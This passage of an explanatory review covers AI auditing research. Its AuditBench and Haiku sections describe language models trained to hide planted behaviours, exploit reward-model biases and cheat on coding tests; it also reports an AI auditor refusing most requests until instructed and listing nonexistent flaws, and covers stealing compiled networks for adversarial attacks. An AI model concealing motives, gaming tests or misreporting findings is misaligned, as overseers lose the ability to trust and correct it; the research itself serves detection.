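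The 46.9% is an average across five white-box tools whose results varied widely. Honesty steering lowered success on those models by 11 points, to about 29%, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any class of model. On the hardest class, models that had learned from demonstrations and had heavier concealment training, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

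Some tools also did much better than average on particular behaviours. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards regulation whenever someone brought up specific AI legislation. In one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with batch prefilling. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. But when the investigator had that model write users' messages in batches, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. This clue helped the investigator find the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with lighter concealment.

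These scores are generous in that an investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and every model in the set had a planted behaviour to find. AuditBench therefore measures how often an auditor catches a problem, but not how often it would report a problem in a sound model.

### Why good tools failed to help the investigator

Before the audits, Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools separately by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test gave the investigator little help in the audits. They call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

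The investigator often used its tools poorly or not at all. It never called the text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With prefilling, it tended to supply words the model would probably have said anyway, which revealed little. The batch versions worked better because a second model did this part of the job.

Some tools also distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the investigator pursued these false confessions. With the Petri conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of the runs where it read the Petri summaries, it used those questions to ask about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which hardly ever came up otherwise. With Petri, it found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared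 with 17 when it relied on its own questions, but it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

Even good evidence may not suggest the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which are closely related to this cheating, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. Someone who already suspects the cheating can easily see that the features fit, but the investigator had to think of it first. Black-box evidence posed the same difficulty. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

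All three failures depend on the investigator's ability, so a stronger model might get more out of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their results are better evidence of what a small model could do with these tools in early 2026 than of how much information the tools' output contains.

### A hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5

The auditing game in the May 2026 paper on natural-language autoencoders seems to contradict AuditBench. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 made by an earlier team, which had first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor.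 The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, won only if it found the motive behind the odd behaviour, which was that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon and was exploiting them. According to Anthropic, auditors with a natural-language autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found descriptions of the model's activations in which the chocolate was identified as a known reward-model bias.

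The two studies agree more than their headline figures suggest. AuditBench asks auditors to find a behaviour, which shows up in a model's answers if the auditor asks the right question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked for a motive, which may not show up at all, because a recipe that includes chocolate reads the same whether the model has a preference for chocolate or is trying to get a high score from a reward model. Reading the internals therefore gives an auditor a natural advantage in finding a motive. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted the quirks that auditors found, the autoencoder made no significant difference, which fits AuditBench. Sparse autoencoders helped little in either study, and AuditBench did not test natural-language autoencoders.

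The second game also used only one model, and AuditBench shows that a tool's usefulness can vary widely between models. The Haiku variant had learned about the biases from invented documents, and document-trained models with lighter concealment were the only class on which AuditBench's white-box tools clearly helped on average. The tool's usefulness also depended on the choice of layer. An autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed references to individual biases but not to reward models, so it would have been much less useful for finding the motive.

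The autoencoder's verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned from the fictitious study, even though the data later used to train it never mentioned the study. The researchers think this later training brought out the hidden knowledge. That is useful in an audit, since a developer can always copy its own model, but it is unclear how much of the verbaliser's output came from the activations and how much from what it had already learned. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued. The change is reasonable for this question, though it favours the tool they were testing. Even with the tool, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time. Anthropic calls the game a toy model and treats the result with caution.

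### Finding the cause in the training data

Auditors in the same game did well without interpretability tools when they could search the right part of the training data. Those given only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. The autoencoder did not help them and was almost a distraction. Auditors who had all the training data did worse, because they expected the cause to be in the later stages of training and looked mainly there.

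Training data also revealed more than conversation did in a study of secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies to serve a particular person's interests. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted such a loyalty in models of three sizes. Their black-box audits found nothing unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured, and detected little even then. A language model that checked samples of the training data did flag planted examples. The study did not test white-box tools, so it offers no evidence on whether they would have done better. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the data.

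Searching training data takes outside-the-box access, but no understanding of the weights.

### Planted flaws in clinical models

AuditBench doesn't penalise false alarms, but a hospital can't investigate every imaginary fault. In a blinded experiment published in November 2026, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang counted false alarms as well as successes. They trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, on records from a large stroke trial. They trained one model of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models and mixed the 24 copies with the clean originals.

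Each flaw is a function $\delta$ added to the model's output:

$$f'(x)=f(x)+\delta(x)$$

The output $f(x)$ is the log-odds of the bad outcome for a patient with characteristics $x$. One kind of flaw subtracts 1 from the log-odds for a subgroup, such as patients above a certain age with a particular deficit. A patient in that group whose predicted risk should be 20% gets a prediction of about 8%. A second reverses the effect of an established risk factor, so that it lowers the predicted risk by as much as it used to raise it. A third adds a jump in the output at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

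The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and its only tool was a calculator that could run code and query the model for predictions. It audited every model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed copies. All three misses were on one model, whose flaw was the weakest of the reversals. A script the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found the flaw in all 24 copies. The comparison favours the script, which also had a list of the established risk factors, although Astra's instructions did name the three kinds of problem to report.

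Astra also reported many other things, and 60% of its 1,089 checkable reports failed a test that compared them with the model's average behaviour. The researchers had fixed this test in advance. Most of the failures described something real but small, usually a minor step in a model whose predictions naturally move in steps. A quarter of the failures, or 15% of all checkable reports, described something the researchers could not find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models. When it found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first, but the first problem it listed for a clean model was more often nonexistent than real.

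White-box access was tested only on the two clean neural networks, which Astra also audited with their weights loaded into the calculator. Astra wrote a formula to imitate each network. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, these formulas scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone. The scores measure how well Astra could describe a network, but they can't show whether the weights would have helped it find flaws, because these two networks had none. The researchers had also added the flaws outside the models, so the weights of a flawed copy would have looked normal.

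An earlier experiment by the same researchers is more informative on that point. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients with brain haemorrhages. They planted relationships in the data, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high, and the networks learned them. With the calculator, Astra detected the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. In 12 of those runs it could see only the networks' predictions, and its estimates were about as accurate as when it had the weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship.

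Without the calculator, Astra had to read the weights as a list of numbers in its prompt. It found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but in only four of six runs on networks of 3,457. Being able to calculate therefore made far more difference than being able to see the weights.

This should hold for many models that make predictions from a short list of inputs. The stroke models took 25 inputs, most of them yes or no, and the auditor could vary each one freely. The same may not hold for a language model, which accepts any text.

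### A bias that word-swapping missed

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, from January 2026, reports a case in which access to the internals did reveal more than a standard black-box test. The usual way to test a lending model for gender bias is to change "male" to "female" in an applicant's profile and compare the answers. But a model may infer gender from an occupation or a turn of phrase, and react to that instead. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, changed the model's internal representation of gender. They replaced the activation $h$ with

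$$h'=h-\rho\,\hat v+\lambda v$$

Here $v$ is a steering vector for gender and $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one. The term $\rho\,\hat v$ removes any gender signal already in the profile, and $\lambda$ then sets a new one, from −1 for masculine to 1 for feminine. The researchers ran the model at 11 values of $\lambda$ and fitted a straight line to its answers. If the probability of a "bad credit" verdict fell from 35% at −1 to 25% at 1, the slope would be −5 points per unit of $\lambda$. A model whose answers didn't depend on gender would have a slope near zero.

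They tried this on language models in four simulated tasks, which were lending, criminal trials, university admissions and medical diagnosis. On loans, Llama 3.1 showed a gap of less than one point between men and women in the word-swapping test, but a sensitivity of about 5 points in the steering test, to the disadvantage of men. In the trial task, the only evidence was something the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream white English. Saul-7B, a legal language model, convicted the two groups at rates about 2.5 points apart, but steering it towards its representation of Black speakers gave a sensitivity of about 20 points towards conviction. Both methods found little bias in admissions and diagnosis, so the steering test doesn't give a high sensitivity on every task.

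The size of these effects is less certain than their existence. A steering vector from a second dataset reduced Saul-7B's score from about 20 points to under 5, though the direction stayed the same. Black-box results were even less stable. When the prompt stated the speaker's race outright, Saul-7B convicted Black speakers about 15 points less often than white ones. Tests with explicit labels and tests with indirect cues may measure different things, and a company's lawyers could pick whichever they preferred.

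Nobody had planted these biases, so Cyberey and colleagues had no known answer to check against. Their best supporting evidence came from another black-box test, in which the measured bias moved towards the steering result when the text contained strong indirect cues to gender. Access to the internals had therefore pointed to a problem that a better-designed black-box test could confirm. The method requires only a direction in the activations that represents gender and someone who can judge that gender ought not to matter, so auditors can use it without knowing how the model reaches its verdict.

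### How far planted behaviours resemble real ones

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what an audit should find, but the planting can itself make the behaviour easier or harder to detect. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) examines this problem. "Model organism" is the field's term for a model with a planted behaviour, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

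Wang and colleagues first re-examined two published collections of models. In one, the original training had taught small models to give only yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether to buy a car. One of these models gave no reasons when asked for them. An auditor would learn nothing by questioning it, but only because the training had damaged its ability to explain anything. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with the same hidden rules and a gentler method, which restored much of their ability to converse.

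Such damage can also distort the results of white-box tools. In the second collection, the logit lens revealed the planted quirk more often in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Training on invented documents caused the opposite problem in at least one case, because it left conspicuous traces of the quirk in the activations. A game could therefore make either kind of tool look better or worse than it would be on an ordinary model.

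The researchers then planted three biases in medical models: tendencies to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, treat young patients aggressively, and give Asian patients low doses. An AI agent that audited 163 versions found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. All three white-box tools helped find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the audits of age bias worse. Black-box audits did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Audits of models that had kept more of their original ability revealed more about the racial bias but less about the gender bias. These are all correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the quality of a model caused the difference.

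Their remedy is to mix the altered weights with the original ones:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{altered}}$$

With $q=1$ the model keeps the whole change, and with $q=0$ it returns to the original. In one model with the age bias, the bias was as strong at $q=0.8$ as at $q=1$ but fell below the researchers' threshold at $q=0.6$. Partly reverting the model also restored some of its medical accuracy and made its reasoning more like the original's. Partial reversion therefore makes the test more realistic, though the bias was still deliberately trained in.

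A bias that arises by accident in ordinary training may be spread more widely through the weights than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit for this reason, and that nobody knows which way of planting best imitates the problems of future models. Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift from such tools on mistakes nobody had planted. A success rate of 58% is therefore useful for comparing tools on the same set of models, but it doesn't mean an auditor would catch 58% of the hidden problems in a commercial model.

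### AI auditors and human ones

An AI auditor's score depends on its instructions as well as its access. In Liu and Yang's simulated experiment, Astra at first refused 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network without the calculator. It argued, correctly, that the question had no unique answer unless someone specified what to compare the predictions with. Adding a paragraph that told it to choose a sensible standard and carry on eliminated the refusals. If the researchers had stopped at the first result, they might have concluded that the task was impossible.

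A human expert might have made that choice unprompted, or might have thought of the cheating when AuditBench's autoencoder showed features about programming contests. An expert might also have been overwhelmed by the output. The raw results of AuditBench's white-box tools were too long and noisy even for the AI investigator, and the researchers had to filter them in several stages first. Sheshadri and colleagues did not give the same models and tools to people, so their figures don't show which is more likely.

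In the stroke experiment, Astra's formulas for the models were more faithful than a simpler one that an analyst might write, but they were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42. Liu and Yang say that such a formula can be tested, but that a clinician could not take it in at a glance. They suggest having the AI propose problems and a program check each one against the model before a person sees the list. The person would then have to judge whether a confirmed problem matters to patients, which takes medical knowledge but no knowledge of the model's weights.

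## Decompilers for software and compiled neural networks

Astra's formulas turned the unreadable stroke models into something a person could at least test. Security analysts have long used decompilers for the same purpose, because they often receive the software they investigate only as machine code. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces the technique to the 1960s. A decompiler's output is easier to check than a description of activations, because researchers can compile it, run it and compare its behaviour with the original program's.

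### What compiling removes

Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries*, describe source code as having two channels. One specifies what the computer does. The other, made up of names, comments and layout, tells people what the code is for. A processor needs only the first, so compiling removes most of the second. One of their examples is a short C function that handles streams of audio or video, shown here with an explanatory note after the double slashes:

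```c
/* Get the synchronizing source for an RTP/RTCP socket */
uint32_t rtp_sess_ssrc(const struct rtp_sock *rs) {   // rs is the connection
    return rs ? rs->enc.ssrc : 0;
}
```

If the caller supplies a connection, the function returns the number that identifies the stream's source. Otherwise it returns 0. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compiled the function, stripped it (deleted the table of names that a compiler normally leaves in the file) and gave the result to Ghidra, a free decompiler developed by the US National Security Agency. Ghidra produced the following code, again shown with explanatory notes:

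```c
ulong FUN_00100d30(long param_1) {       // named after its address
    uint local_14;                       // made-up variable name
    if (param_1 == 0) {
        local_14 = 0;
    } else {
        local_14 = *(uint *)(param_1 + 4);   // this was rs->enc.ssrc
    }
    return (ulong)local_14;
}
```

A patient reader can work out that the function fetches a number stored four bytes past some address, but not that the number identifies a stream. Ghidra also declared the argument a whole number, although the original was a pointer to a structure with named fields. The name `rtp_sess_ssrc` would have survived if the program had not been stripped. Companies often strip commercial software to save space and protect their intellectual property, and much malware is stripped too.

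Different source code can compile to the same machine code, so no decompiler can be sure of recovering the original text. The programmer might originally have written this function with `if` and `else`. Shimane and colleagues therefore describe the aim as rebuilding a higher-level version that preserves the program's behaviour and as much of its structure as possible.

### How Ghidra rebuilds a program

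According to its documentation, Ghidra follows the basic design in Cristina Cifuentes's 1994 thesis on decompilation. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, describe much the same sequence for modern decompilers in general:

1. Loading: the decompiler reads the file format and finds the parts that contain instructions.
2. Disassembly: it turns the bytes into processor instructions and looks for the start and end of each function.
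3. Intermediate representation: it rewrites the instructions in a simpler common language.
4. Analysis: it works out types and variables and simplifies the code.
5. Control-flow recovery: it reconstructs loops and if/else statements from jumps between blocks of code.
6. Output: it chooses names and prints the result, usually as C.

Ghidra's *P-Code Reference Manual* explains that Ghidra translates each processor instruction into p-code, a common language of basic arithmetic and logical operations, so the same analysis works for many types of processor. Ghidra's *Decompiler Analysis Engine* explains that Ghidra then deletes the many instruction side effects that nothing later in the function uses. It also infers types from use, so a value that goes into a floating-point instruction is probably a floating-point number. Finally, it applies a long list of rewriting rules, some of which undo the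 compiler's optimisations. For example, processors multiply faster than they divide, so a compiler may replace a division by 3 with a multiplication by 1,431,655,766 and then discard the lowest 32 bits of the result. Ghidra restores the division, which is easier for an analyst to read.

To recover the control flow, Ghidra builds a graph of which blocks of code can follow which. In the streaming example, one block tests the argument and leads to either of two others, and both of those lead to the return. Ghidra recognises this diamond shape as an if/else.

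According to the documentation, machine code doesn't record such things explicitly, so the decompiler can only infer them. Where Ghidra can't infer something, it usually marks the gap in its output. For instance, the type `undefined4` means four bytes of unknown type. These marks make the output ugly, but they show readers which parts the decompiler couldn't work out.

### Clean code with the wrong behaviour

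Liu, Huang and colleagues compare the output of two free decompilers, angr and Ghidra, on a function that checks five whole numbers in turn and returns the position of the first one that isn't above zero. The angr version is a tidy chain of conditions that is easier to follow than the original. But it declares the numbers unsigned, which means they can't be negative, so the bits that stand for −1 instead stand for 4,294,967,295, which passes the check for being above zero. The Ghidra version is hard to read and includes the expression `(0 < e) + 4`, which works because C counts a true comparison as 1, but it gives the right answer for every input they tried.

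They then tested five decompilers on 640 compiled programs, using language models to repair output that didn't compile. The best pairing of decompiler and language model reproduced the original's printed output exactly in only 1.2% of cases. With the compiler's most aggressive optimisation, the decompiled code was the least readable but behaved most like the original. The choice of decompiler mattered far more than the choice of language model.

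Many newer decompilers use language models for more than repairs. Some rewrite the output of Ghidra or its commercial rival Hex-Rays, and others translate machine code directly into C. Both approaches produce code that looks much more like something a programmer would write. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (September 2026), Liu, Raff and Micinski tested whether this code also behaves like the original program.

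Their main example is a function called `decode6`. It numbers the cells of a grid that is divided into bands six columns wide, with the last band taking whatever columns remain. Given a cell's number $v$, the grid's width $W$ and its height $H$, the function returns the cell's column $x$ and row $y$. It first calculates the number of full bands, $m$, and the band in which the cell seems to lie, $c$:

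$$m=\left\lfloor\frac{W-4}{6}\right\rfloor,\qquad c=\left\lfloor\frac{v}{6H}\right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. If $c$ is less than $m$, the cell is in a full band and the band's width $D$ is 6. Otherwise the function sets $c$ to $m$ and $D$ to $W-6m$. It then calculates

$$r=v-6Hc,\qquad x=6c+(r\bmod D),\qquad y=H-1-\left\lfloor\frac{r}{D}\right\rfloor$$

A grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high has two full bands of 48 cells each and a last band four columns wide. Cell 100 is in the last band, with $r=100-96=4$, so the function returns column 12 and row 6.

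SK2Decompile, a language-model decompiler, produced a shorter version that uses a single variable for both the fixed 6 and the changeable $D$. When the function reaches the last band, that variable changes from 6 to 4, so the later formulas skip two bands of width 4 instead of 6. For cell 100, $r$ becomes $100-64=36$, and the function returns column 8 and row −2, a row that doesn't exist.

LLM4Decompile made a subtler mistake. The original divides to decide whether a cell is in the last band, as in the formula for $c$. The rewritten version checks whether $v\geq 6Hm$, which is equivalent in ordinary arithmetic. But the program's 64-bit numbers only go up to about $9.2\times10^{18}$. On a grid ten billion columns wide and a billion rows high, the product exceeds this limit and wraps round to a negative number, so the function puts cell 0 in the last band. Few people need a grid that large,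 but attackers often look for inputs that cause overflows, and a security analyst who read this version would find one that isn't in the original check.

Both rewritten versions passed all ten tests supplied with `decode6`. When Liu, Raff and Micinski tried 100 new inputs, SK2Decompile's version matched the original on 70 and LLM4Decompile's on 66, while the raw output of Ghidra and of Hex-Rays matched on all 100. Passing ten tests would put the failure rate below about 26% if the tests were a fair sample, but these used only numbers from 0 to 124 and never reached the last band, which left a whole branch of the function untested. The researchers generated the new inputs to explore the function rather than to represent ordinary use, so the 30% and 34% failure rates don't predict how often the rewritten versions would fail in practice.

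### More code that compiles, less that matches

The researchers produced the new inputs by fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. They ran each decompiled function on the same inputs as the original and compared the returned values, the data written to memory and any crashes. A function counted as matching only if it agreed with the original on every input. Another input could still reveal a difference, so the matching rates below are upper limits. They cover 291 functions from software libraries on GitHub.

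| Decompiler | Compiles | Matches the original |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% |
| DeGPT-Qwen, rewriting Ghidra's output | 74% | 69% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 80% | 71% |
| SK2Decompile, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 41% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2, translating machine code directly | 41% | 28% |

When Ghidra's output compiled, it nearly always behaved like the original. LLM4Decompile's rewrites of that output compiled more often, but nearly a third of the functions that compiled behaved differently from the original. Rewriting fixed 42 functions but broke 77 that had behaved correctly.

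The supplied tests missed many of these errors. On older collections of functions that came with tests, 4.9% of the versions that passed every test still differed from the original on some new input. Most of these faulty versions returned or stored a wrong value without crashing, so nothing would have alerted the user.

On 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities, LLM4Decompile raised the share that compiled from Ghidra's 30% to 64% and the share that matched from 27% to 38%. But in 25 functions, an input that crashed the original no longer crashed the rewritten version, which never happened with Ghidra's own output. This is the most worrying result for security analysts, because someone who tested only the rewritten code with that input could conclude that the program was safe.

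Liu, Raff and Micinski attribute much of the problem to how language models fill in what Ghidra and Hex-Rays leave unresolved. An expression such as `*(_DWORD*)(a1+40)` means "the four bytes stored 40 bytes past `a1`". To write natural C, the model has to give that item a name and a type, even though the compiled program contains neither. Among functions that compiled, 53% of those where the model introduced a field, type or function call differed from the original, compared with 20% of the rest. The model may both introduce more elements and make more errors when a function is difficult, so this doesn't prove that the additions cause the errors. DeGPT-Qwen made small edits and left most placeholders alone, and its successes and failures stayed close to Ghidra's.

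The training of these models also favours code that looks right. LLM4Decompile learned to predict the original source token by token. One of SK2Decompile's rewards was zero if the code didn't compile, and otherwise 1 plus a bonus for using the same placeholder names as the reference. Neither kind of training checks whether the decompiled function returns the right answer, and natural-language autoencoders have the same weakness.

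### Checking a version that people can read

An analyst may still prefer the readable version if a program can check it against something more reliable. *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) presents SymDec, a tool that checks the readable version against the original program. It analyses both symbolically, using variables in place of specific inputs, to look for an input that would make their behaviour differ. It then runs both on that input and gives the result to a language model, which repairs the readable version. SymDec needs the original machine code but not the source code.

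*Faultless* (2026) describes a tool that tries to prove that two functions are equivalent. An analyst can use it to compare a language model's version of a function with a conventional decompiler's output. The tool returns either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent", and some pairs that get the second result are equivalent. A successful proof would let people read the model's clean version without having to trust the model. However, that version would still contain any mistake the conventional decompiler had made, such as angr's unsigned numbers.

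Such checks are still uncommon in research on decompilers. Of the 116 studies in Shimane and colleagues' survey that used machine learning to decompile code, 89 judged the output at least partly by how closely items in it matched a reference. Far fewer ran the code to test it. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several language-model decompilers on 45,000 samples. Agent4Decompile, which gives the model feedback from compiling and running its code, was best at producing code that compiles and behaves like the original, but other methods did better on readability.

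### Recovering a compiled neural network

Companies sometimes compile neural networks too, so that they run faster on phones and other small devices. Compilers such as TVM and GLOW turn a network into an ordinary executable file. The compiler turns each operator (a standard step, such as adding two lists of numbers) into one or more machine-code functions, and may merge several operators into one function. Ghidra can decompile these functions, but its output is many pages of loops and arithmetic. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) explains that this isn't enough, because people want to recover the network's design and weights rather than C statements.

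*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) decompiles neural networks that were compiled with TVM or GLOW. It first uses Ghidra to decompile the functions, then has to recognise the operators. In files compiled with TVM, the machine code reveals the dimensions of each function's inputs and outputs, which often narrows the possibilities to a few. For example, a function that turns a 1 × 1,000 × 1 × 1 table of numbers into a 1 × 1,000 table is only changing the layout. When several candidates remain, GPT-4o reads the decompiled code and picks one.

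Next, NeuroDeX recovers the operators' settings, or attributes. The most important operator in image recognition is convolution, which slides a small square of weights over an image. If the square is $K$ pixels wide, moves $S$ pixels at a time and starts from an image with $P$ extra pixels on each side, then an input of height $I$ produces an output of height

$$O=\left\lfloor\frac{I+2P-K}{S}\right\rfloor+1$$

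NeuroDeX has the values of $I$, $O$ and $K$ and tries values for the other two. Suppose the input height is 28, the output height is 14 and the square is 3 pixels wide. A step of 1 gives an output of at least 26, and a step of 2 without extra pixels gives 13. A step of 2 with one extra pixel gives 14, so NeuroDeX chooses those values. Other settings are visible in the code. For example, an operator that averages squares of 7 × 7 pixels multiplies by 1/49, so the number 0.020408 appears repeatedly. GPT-4o sometimes got these settings wrong. In one case it inferred a square 17 pixels wide from 0.00591716, which is 1/169, when the correct width was 13.

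To find out how the operators connect, NeuroDeX runs the file on one input and records where each function reads and writes its data. If a function reads from where another has just written, it takes that function's output as its input. Any input in the right format works, even a meaningless image, because every operator runs regardless of the input. NeuroDeX then copies the weights from memory, restores their usual order and builds the whole network in PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks.

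Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 executables made from 12 networks, most of them image classifiers and the largest with 138 million weights. Of the executables, 88 used ordinary weights. NeuroDeX identified about 99% of operators correctly in the TVM files and 98% in the GLOW files, and after correction the recovered networks were nearly identical to the originals. For half of the mistakes in identifying operators, someone had to look at the decompiled code. One recovered network matched its executable on only 96.4% of images but matched the uncompiled network completely. Li and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to precision lost in compiling.

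The other eight files were quantized, meaning the compiler had converted the weights to less precise whole numbers to save memory. NeuroDeX could not always separate the scaling factors from other multiplications in the code, so it sometimes estimated them from the executable's outputs for 5,000 images. Out of 1,000 possible answers, the recovered networks gave the same top answer as the executable 72% of the time on average. The lowest match rate was 26.4%, compared with at most 0.6% for new networks with the same design trained on the same 5,000 images.

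NeuroDeX uses a language model more safely than LLM4Decompile does. It uses GPT-4o for narrow questions about operators and settings, and reads the weights directly from memory. If GPT-4o picks the wrong operator, the recovered network usually crashes or produces outputs that differ from the executable's, and the operator can then be corrected.

Earlier tools had shown that such recovery was possible, but they had more restrictions. BTD, a decompiler by Liu, Yuan and colleagues, produced correct descriptions of 59 of 65 executables and recovered over 100 million weights of one network with an error rate below 0.1%. It used a separately trained model to recognise operators for each compiler version. Li and colleagues found that many of BTD's training examples also appeared in its test data. When they removed the overlap, its average accuracy at recognising operators was between 55% and 80%,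 depending on the compiler. BTD also worked only on the x86 processors common in PCs. DnD handled several kinds of processor but not the compiler's optimisations, and its developers tested it on three small networks.

### Weights without an explanation

One of the networks that NeuroDeX recovered classifies facial expressions into eight categories. It has 46 operators and about 8.8 million weights. Before decompiling the network, someone with the app could run it on photographs and see its outputs. Decompiling it gives them white-box access, so they can also calculate gradients, fine-tune the network or apply interpretability tools.

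They still don't know why the network classifies a particular face as angry. A person chose the 46 operators, and someone who knows the field can understand them quickly, but training set the 8.8 million numbers. NeuroDeX copies those numbers, which doesn't show what they do. An auditor who wanted to know whether the network makes more mistakes on older faces would have to test it on photographs, which was already possible with the compiled file. In this respect, decompiling a network gives people less understanding than decompiling software does, even when the copy is nearly perfect. Ghidra's output for the streaming function at least shows the rule it follows.

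The method is also of little use for auditing chatbots. Li and colleagues know of no mature way to compile a language model into a standalone file, and the software that runs these models usually loads the weights separately. If a developer publishes the weights, auditors can download them without decompiling anything. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, outsiders have no file to decompile. Network decompilers are therefore most useful for smaller models in apps and devices whose makers don't cooperate with an audit.

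An auditor who recovers a network without its maker's help does the same technical work as a thief, and most researchers in this area describe their work as a study of theft. A competitor could copy a network that a company had trained on private data. An attacker could use the recovered weights to design inputs that fool the original, and Liu, Yuan and colleagues showed that BTD made such attacks more effective. Many thieves don't need a decompiler. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study that found that 41% of apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models, and that 66% of the protected models could still be extracted. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews other tools that convert compiled networks back into a form suitable for white-box attacks, and concludes that compiling offers little protection once an attacker can calculate gradients.

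Companies could make recovery harder by obfuscating the compiled code, or deliberately making it difficult to analyse. Li and colleagues accept that this might stop NeuroDeX from recognising operators and settings. However, the compilers don't offer obfuscation directly, and some forms of it could make the network slower or less accurate. Obfuscation would also block auditors who don't have the company's permission.

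## Recovering readable programs from trained transformers

Turning a network's weights into readable code, which NeuroDeX doesn't attempt, requires a programming language whose operations are things a transformer can do.

### RASP and Tracr

Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced such a language, RASP, in 2021. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, match its main operations to the parts of a transformer:

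- An element-wise operation changes each item in a sequence separately, as a multilayer perceptron does.
- `select` compares the items at every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, much as attention scores do.
- `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head does when it mixes values.

The following program works out, at each letter of a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The notes on the right give its results for "xacx":

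```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")                # 1, 0, 0, 1
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)   # this position and all earlier ones
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)         # 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2
```

At the third letter, `select` has marked the first three positions. Their values are 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 1/3.

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. It turns each element-wise operation into a multilayer perceptron and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head, then arranges these in layers. Each variable gets its own separate part of the residual stream. The transformer for the "x" program needs only 14 numbers per token, 12 of them for the input. Researchers can use such transformers to test interpretability tools because they already know the right explanation.

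In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) tried to reverse Tracr's compilation by training a network on about 533,000 random RASP programs paired with their compiled weights. On new examples, 73% of the programs it wrote did the same thing as the original. But Tracr's weights are mostly zeros and neatly arranged, while ordinary training produces weights that are dense and less orderly. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it could handle. Thurnherr and Riesen add that a person may need some minutes to understand even 5 to 12 lines of RASP.

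### An exact program of 16 million lines

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for recovering programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way. The programs are written in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP in which `aggregate` weights positions by softmax instead of averaging the marked ones equally. This allows a program to reproduce a real attention head.

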